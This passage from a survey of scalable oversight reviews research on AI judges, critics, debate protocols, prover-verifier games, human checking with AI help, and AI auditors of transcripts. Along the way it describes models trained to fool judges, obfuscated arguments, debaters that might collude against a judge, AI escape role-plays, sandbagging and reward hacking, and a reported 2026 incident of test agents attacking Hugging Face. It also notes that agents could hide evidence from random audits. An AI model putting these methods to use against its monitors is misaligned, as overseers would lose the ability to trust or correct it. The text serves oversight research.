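Removing every wrong grade wouldn't distinguish the two judges either, because both would then score 100% on the graded changes and still differ on changes that the engineers would misjudge. AISI makes the general point in its agenda that infinitely many rules can fit the same training data and give different answers on other data. Which rule a model learns depends on features of the model and its training that researchers understand poorly.

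Burns and colleagues found that larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, perhaps because the supervisors were also models, whose mistakes are hard to predict. But they warn that people's mistakes may be easier to learn. Language models are exposed to far more human writing in training than to the errors of any particular small model, so a future model may learn in detail what people believe and approve of.

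One response is to train without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and in which the model can predict each label from the rest. On school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels. On a third dataset, which tests how helpful answers are, it worked better than training on crowdsourced human labels. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without using human labels. It did about as well overall as one trained with them, but worse on mathematics and code.

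But the labels can fit together for the wrong reason. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only from an easier task. Some methods used prompts, and others used a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. The researchers knew the right answers and added features that might distract a model from them.

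In one test, a model had to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense mostly changed it by less than 2. In another test, the model had to say whether political statements were true. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were true.

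The methods also had trouble when problems were rare, which matters for a company looking for a few malicious changes among many safe ones. The researchers trained methods on sets of computer commands in which 99% or 100% were safe, then measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a safe one. Guessing would score 50%, and no method trained on these commands scored above 75%. A probe trained instead only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

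When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the mathematics. Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably. The study covered two Llama models and no methods that fine-tune the model, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the tests were unrealistic.

The researchers could see these failures only because they had the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that for work nobody can grade, a method could keep failing unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Developers can build more tests like theirs, with known answers and misleading cues, to identify judges that track approval rather than truth, but a judge that passes has resisted only the cues the testers thought to include.

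## Does adding a critic or an opponent make the judge harder to fool?

A critic can make the judge harder to fool if it finds flaws that the judge would have missed and the judge can check them. For example, checking a claim that a new login function crashes when the password field is empty takes far less work than checking a whole 5,000-line code change. A false alarm does little harm if the judge checks it instead of trusting the critic.

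### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a version in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides who wins. In their holiday example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument until a debater has no reply that could change the person's mind. The person never sees most of the arguments for and against each place, but a strong opponent would have raised the most damaging one.

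A judge program H that runs in polynomial time can settle problems in NP by checking a single proposed answer. With an opponent, it can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1

which reads "there is a statement x that H accepts whatever the opponent replies". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

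Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven:

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. She says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes the second of these.
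4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15, and the judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5.

The judge checked four sums and one number. For the primes below 2^100 (about 10^30), it would need to check only 100 sums and one number. If Alice had given the right total and counts, Bob could not have won.

Debate works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the prime-counting example, if Alice gives a false total, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false. But Bob has to know which half, and the best method the paper cites for counting primes takes exponential time. The PSPACE result therefore assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

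### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For one of the company's code changes, that would mean documentation that explains every part of the code and answers every plausible objection in advance.

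Debates that zoom in on one part of an argument are much shorter, but they suffer from *obfuscated arguments*, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. Take a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which. Each time he guesses a range, Alice divides it into smaller ones, so he will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

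*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can check. Alice gets a larger reward the further Bob's probability is from the truth, but only if she names the right direction.

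Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one must be false and each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she is probably right, but Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't locate herself.

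Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, and the paper's bound on how much includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each round has to be limited to a few subclaims.

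Bob can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that holds up under some doubt about its parts. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. If two of those eight are wrong, there is no longer a majority. Choosing the two at random gives each of the eight a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps is less stable because one wrong step breaks it. Choosing that step at random gives each step a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

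With a stable argument that has d levels, an honest Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers some questions wrongly, her maximum expected reward falls in proportion to the share she gets wrong, apart from a small error term. In principle, developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training had worked. But with ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed average is only 1/256, which might be hard to measure when the reward for a single round can be as high as 1.

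To avoid accepting false claims, the protocol rejects any claim for which Alice has no stable argument, including some true ones. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

A working debate protocol would be only part of the case for trusting an AI system. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list four things developers would have to show: that the system has become good at debate, that doing well at debate means it is mostly honest, that it stays about as honest once in use, and that the setting it is used in can tolerate some errors.

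### Debates between real models

Early experiments gave mixed results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), language models judged debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

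Letting the judge answer alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat. Debate clearly beat it when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. On most other questions the gain was small or absent, and the weakest judge did better alone. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the strong model argued for the answer it preferred. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The judge caught many more wrong answers when there was an opponent, but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

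*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model defended only its own answers and there was no critic.

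The judges' scores are in *macro-F1*, which averages a score for identifying right answers with one for identifying wrong answers. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41% because it never identifies a wrong answer. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

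| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge did its own checking (no critic → critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
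| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. Reducing false acceptances is more useful when a judge supplies the reward for training, because each one rewards the generator for a wrong answer. The 14-point gain on code depended partly on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the judges' performance without a critic, and the gain from adding one shrank to 7.3 points. The researchers treat this smaller figure as more reliable.

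Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. Transcript reviews repeatedly showed the unsuccessful judges accepting the critic's objection without checking it.

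The critic made a difference when the strong model judged answers better than the weaker model did. It was not enough for the strong model to be better at judging answers than at solving the problems, since that was true in all five pairings, including the two where the critic made no difference.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. The company could therefore ask for one critique of each code change and skip the debate, at least when it only needs a verdict. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

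With a critic, the successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, so a developer who trusted the critic could get about the same accuracy by using its verdicts directly. The weaker judge is worth keeping if the critic might mislead it, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. With only five pairings, it is also hard to separate the two conditions from each other and from general ability, since the successful pairings used the most capable models.

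### How far ahead can the debaters be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the supervised model becomes more capable than its overseer. They measured the gap in Elo points, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. They fitted curves for four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the model were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

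| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for debate means that the judge gained almost no information from the debate, since a judge that picks a side at random would be right half the time. This estimate is far higher than those for the other games, but random play almost never succeeds in those games.

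More encouragingly, better judges won more often. More capable debaters did not fool them more often, partly because the two debaters were equally matched, so a more persuasive liar also faced a more persuasive opponent. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Flaws the judge overlooks and flaws it misjudges

A critic helps a judge that would overlook a flaw, but not one that fails to recognise the flaw even when it is pointed out. An experiment with a simplified version of the party game Codenames separated the two cases. A model gives a one-word clue and lists the words it is meant to suggest. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, and stops if it hits one of four "bad" words. An overseer has to predict whether the program will guess all the listed words before it hits a bad one.

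The researchers built overseers with known faults. One ignored two of the four bad words, and another considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. The critic pointed out bad words that the program might guess too early. The clues came either from a language model trained against the overseer or from a best-of-N search over eight random clues. The table shows how often the overseer's verdict was right:

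| Overseer's fault | Trained model, no critic | Trained model, critic | Search, no critic | Search, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores two bad words | 71% | 91% | 34% | 100% |
| Underestimates two bad words | 71% | 72% | 33% | 35% |

The critic largely fixed the first fault and did almost nothing for the second.

Best-of-N also exploited the faulty overseers more than the trained model did. When the overseer simply predicted the score and ignored two bad words, its prediction was about 4.2 correct guesses for either method, but the trained model's clues earned 2.8 and best-of-N's earned 2.2. This is surprising, since training usually moves a generator further towards a judge's errors than a short search does. The researchers were not sure of the cause, but suspected that best-of-N picked up on random quirks of the guessing program. The game is very simple and the trained model was small,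 so the comparison may not carry over to other tasks.

### Training the critic and the generator together

A fixed critic has blind spots that a generator can learn to exploit, so developers can train both at once. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a critic name one thing that was probably wrong with each answer, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside check, such as looking up the fact or running the test, then determined whether the critic was right. If it was, the critic scored 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the scores were reversed.

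The method relies on a simple identity. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. Then

answer a meets every requirement exactly when the minimum of R(a, c) over all c is 1

A perfect critic would find that minimum, so one check would be as good as checking every requirement. A real critic only approximates it.

Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 for the critic. On programming, the critic raised the average score across several benchmarks only from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of tests reached 55.9 and ran about 40 times as many tests.

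Wu and colleagues also tried training the generator against a frozen critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted to it. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training. When a smaller model wrote biographies, a slightly higher share of its facts were correct with the frozen critic (82.5%) than with the trained one (81.7%), partly because it stated fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography with the frozen critic, fewer than before training, and 21.6 with the trained critic.

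The outside check is essential. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. The company can run a critic's proposed test on a code change as a reliable check, but it has no such test for a critic's claim that the change will be hard to maintain.

In a *prover-verifier game*, researchers train the judge against a model rewarded for fooling it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a large generator school mathematics problems and either a helpful or a sneaky role. The generator earned reward for solutions that a small judge rated as convincing, provided they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new judge on data that included solutions from all the earlier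 generators.

Each new judge was generally harder to fool, in that a sneaky generator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The judge's size mattered a great deal:

- A judge with a hundredth of the generator's training compute resisted every attack after the first round, for as long as the researchers ran them.
- A judge with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.
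- With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable.
- A judge as large as the generator did not become more robust, perhaps because the generator could easily predict the mistakes of a model so like itself.

Kirchner and colleagues note that better training settings might have changed the results for the largest and smallest judges.

The game also affected how clearly the generator wrote. Training the generator only for correct final answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. After the game, the helpful generator's solutions were as easy to check as at the start and more often correct, though less often correct than those of the generator trained for correctness alone. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the judge and reward the generator.

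### What happens when the judge gets a debate wrong?

Human judges of debates can be fooled too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while the facts of the case stayed the same. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

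The researchers kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. But a model trained to win debates would also learn to use whatever sways its judge.

Lechner and colleagues studied what such mistakes do to training. In their model, one debater proposes an answer and argues for it, and the other responds. The debaters never see the correct answers, and they have to learn from the judge's verdicts which arguments it will accept.

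If the two debaters compete, the responder needs the right incentive. If its only goal is to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, it has no reason to challenge weak arguments, because in the worst case every claim it faces is irrefutable and it loses every debate whatever its strategy. In one example, the debaters then give the wrong answer in at least a quarter of rounds on average, however long they train. If the responder instead tries to avoid only the defeats it could have prevented, they make at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average.

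Even with this better incentive, competition can fail where cooperation succeeds. Another example combines one easy question, where the verdict always reveals the answer, with many questions where the proposer has to guess which of two arguments will work. Guessing loses at most half of those debates, and no strategy can guarantee fewer losses. A proposer that also gets the easy question wrong half the time does no worse by this worst-case standard, so it can keep making that mistake forever. Debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. Meeting the worst-case standard therefore doesn't guarantee learning, though real competing debaters could still learn the easy answer.

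A single wrong verdict from the judge can lead debaters to make many mistakes. Let d be the most mistakes that the best cooperating debaters would make with a judge that is always right. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some kinds of judge, k wrong verdicts force any debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to k·d. They also found a strategy that makes at most 16·k·d mistakes on average, so the first result cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

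Suppose the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 debates, or 1%, and d is 10. With this judge, the debaters could make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, or 10% of their answers. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each prediction, 100 wrong labels in a problem of similar difficulty would cause closer to 140 mistakes, ignoring constants. The proof uses specially constructed judges, so real judges may cause fewer mistakes.

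## Do people check better with a judge's help, and what should they check themselves?

AI help makes people better at finding flaws, at least in code and summaries, but it has not reliably made them better at deciding whether an AI's answer is right. In two trials with about 300 people in total, participants who questioned a model or researched its answers were on average slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every answer. Even with help, people can check only a small share of a model's outputs, so it also matters which ones they check.

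### Early trials

Saunders and colleagues, who measured the gap between detecting a flaw and naming it, also tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. In their 2022 experiment, people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. This doesn't guarantee fairer grades, since some of the extra flaws may be trivial.

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, also from 2022, participants answered multiple-choice questions after chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long passages. Participants did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning had helped, such as asking for specific facts first or presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question.

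Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be partly because people ask more about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

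That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one evaluates any answers. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55% alone. The model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, the pair scores 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%. The person would add nothing to a better model that also knew everything they know.

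### A critic for code reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a judge's help on a more realistic task. The OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques of code. To know which bugs to look for, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. They also asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

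Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and took about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and look things up. Some started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Finally, contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors did, but it had an advantage because most of its training examples also contained inserted bugs. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors still preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

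Contractors wrote much more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help than alone, but these reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they were no more thorough but had fewer of both. CriticGPT found most of the bugs, and the contractors removed some of its mistakes. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones.

A critic that makes more comments will probably find more real bugs and also invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search:

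1. CriticGPT must quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It writes four versions.
2. A reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. CriticGPT extends each of the two with another quotation and comment, again in four versions, and the program again keeps the best two.
4. After four rounds, there are 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8). The program picks the one with the highest value of

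reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

where the developer sets m. Suppose one critique has two quotations and a score of 1.0, while another has five quotations and a score of 0.4. At m = 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. At m = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Raising m therefore produces more real bugs and more invented ones, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect human feedback and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

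They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed answers rated flawless without seeing a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were already more likely to have problems.

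### When checking adds nothing

A reviewer who reads a list of possible bugs can test each one, but it is harder to decide whether to believe a plausible answer in an unfamiliar subject. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments, using two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time.

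In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both options.

People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The researchers told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became much more accurate by imitating their questioning, but this made no clear difference.

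In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model itself switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. A model that had consistent but mistaken beliefs, or that deceived skilfully, would be harder to catch this way.

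The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

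| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% |
| Ten people with web search but no AI | 73% |

Each freelancer did about 16 hours of research and ended up about as accurate as someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers. The research made the freelancers more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers think people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer. For example, a wrong legal answer might cite four real rules and misapply one of them, and looking up the rules would make the answer seem more reliable.

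Paying $15 for each correct answer, which the researchers introduced partway through, did not prevent this, and neither did recording a first estimate before seeing the answer. The research questions may have failed because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The ten people without AI were too few for firm conclusions, but their result suggests that people could answer questions independently, and someone could then spend more time on those where they and the model disagree. If the people's mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have agreed with it on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers would have been right. The other 38% could then have been checked more closely. People and models probably find some of the same questions hard, so the real gain would be smaller. Agreement is also much weaker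 evidence when people see the AI's answer first, because they tend to repeat its mistakes.

### When there is too much to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. The three reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

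For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. METR found that these agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

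The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the case, and it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR also could not rule out that the AI readers had misled it on purpose, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running the same model as the readers, GPT-5.6 Sol.

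The investigators tried to check the AI's work, but it ran to well over a thousand pages, and short extracts from the transcripts made little sense out of context. METR expects that some errors remain. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

Some claims were easier to check than others. To find out whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators randomly chose 100 of the tens of thousands of messages agents had sent one another and looked for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. They did not have to trust an AI reader's overall impression.

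CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, used AI reviewers to look for cheating in its tests because it had too many transcripts to read by hand. At Anthropic, a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company's work and did not flag two harmless ones. A model that hid its sabotage better would be a harder test.

### How false alarms use up reviewers' time

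METR did not know how many problems its AI readers had missed. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how many problems five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, missed in transcripts that people had already labelled. The models looked for *reward hacking* (here, cheating on a test task) and *sandbagging* (hiding an ability).

The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging while falsely flagging 5% of innocent transcripts. The sandbagging was mostly artificial. Researchers had told models to sabotage their tasks and then removed those instructions from the models' written reasoning, so real cases may be easier or harder to find.

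Even a 5% false-alarm rate can create a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. The table applies the sandbagging figures to 10,000 transcripts, assuming that a person needs half an hour to check each one the auditor flags.

| Transcripts with sandbagging | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are real | Human time per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 47 minutes |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 3.6 hours |
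| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 32 hours |

The auditor still saves a lot of time. If 1% of transcripts contain sandbagging, a person reading at random would need about 50 hours to find a case. But in that row of the table, reviewers spend 86% of their time on false alarms, and the auditor still misses 20 cases. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to review. They concluded that the auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

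Estimating a rate is easier because the known errors can be subtracted:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the auditor flags 8% of transcripts, the estimate is (8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4%. Nobody has to know which flags are real. But when misbehaviour is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. An auditor that flags 5.75% of transcripts gives an estimate of 1%, but if its false-alarm rate on these transcripts is really 5.75% instead of 5%, there may be no misbehaviour. People therefore need to remeasure the error rates when the transcripts change.

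Training can also teach an auditor to raise false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for findings that a judge rated as concerning or for reporting planted behaviours. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which was harder to exploit. False alarms stayed rare only if the training included models with nothing to find.

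### Checking at random

People can estimate how often something goes wrong by checking a random sample, even if the judge can't locate the failures. Suppose the engineers check 300 randomly chosen code changes and find no failures. If 1% of all the changes were bad, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

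If they do find failures, the limit rises:

| Failures in 300 checks | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Random checks are a poor way to rule out rare disasters. A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 bad changes in a million. To show that fewer than one change in 10,000 contains a backdoor, the engineers would have to check about 30,000 changes and find no backdoors. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every failure. If they miss half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the failure rate is below 2%.

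Random checks can also discourage misconduct by an agent that expects them. In the economics of crime, a penalty deters when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from misconduct

If an audit catches 1% of violations, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter them. Such penalties are hard to impose on people, who have limited wealth and can refuse a job, but developers can write them into an AI agent's training objective. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditors will check. If the agent can erase the evidence, developers have to make misconduct less rewarding or harder to conceal. Under stronger auditing, the violations that still happen are also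 better hidden.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A company can also have people check the cases where the judge is least reliable. For example, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends having the judge compare two answers twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks a different answer the second time, the company counts the result as a tie or sends it to a person.

Another option is to use several judges. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests committees of models that accept an answer only if every member agrees. This rule rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If three judges each accept 95% of the right answers and their errors are independent, all three accept only about 86%. People could then check the answers on which the judges disagree, but nobody would check a wrong answer that all the judges mistakenly accept.

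*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), uses human labels to decide which cases to escalate. The judge gives a confidence with each verdict, and people label a sample of cases. The method then picks a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least as often as the user requires, say 90% of the time. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger judge or remain undecided so a person can take them. The guaranteed agreement rate is an average over cases above the threshold, and it holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

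Escalating the cases a judge is unsure about doesn't catch its confident mistakes. Suppose a judge is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 changes and is wrong on 30% of those and 3% of the other 9,000. People who check all the unsure cases can correct 300 mistakes, but the other 270 are in cases that no one checks. A random check of 300 confident cases would find about nine of these, which would show the company that confident mistakes exist, though it would correct very few of them.

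### Combining a few human labels with many scores

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its million changes is acceptable. The judge can score them all, but it makes mistakes. The engineers make fewer mistakes, but they can check only a few hundred. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

estimate = (judge's average over all outputs) + (average of human label − judge's label on a random sample)

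The second term corrects for the judge's bias. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of all the changes. The engineers check 400 at random and find that the judge wrongly accepted 48 (12%) and wrongly rejected 8 (2%). The correction is 2 − 12, or −10 percentage points, so they estimate that 50% of the changes are acceptable.

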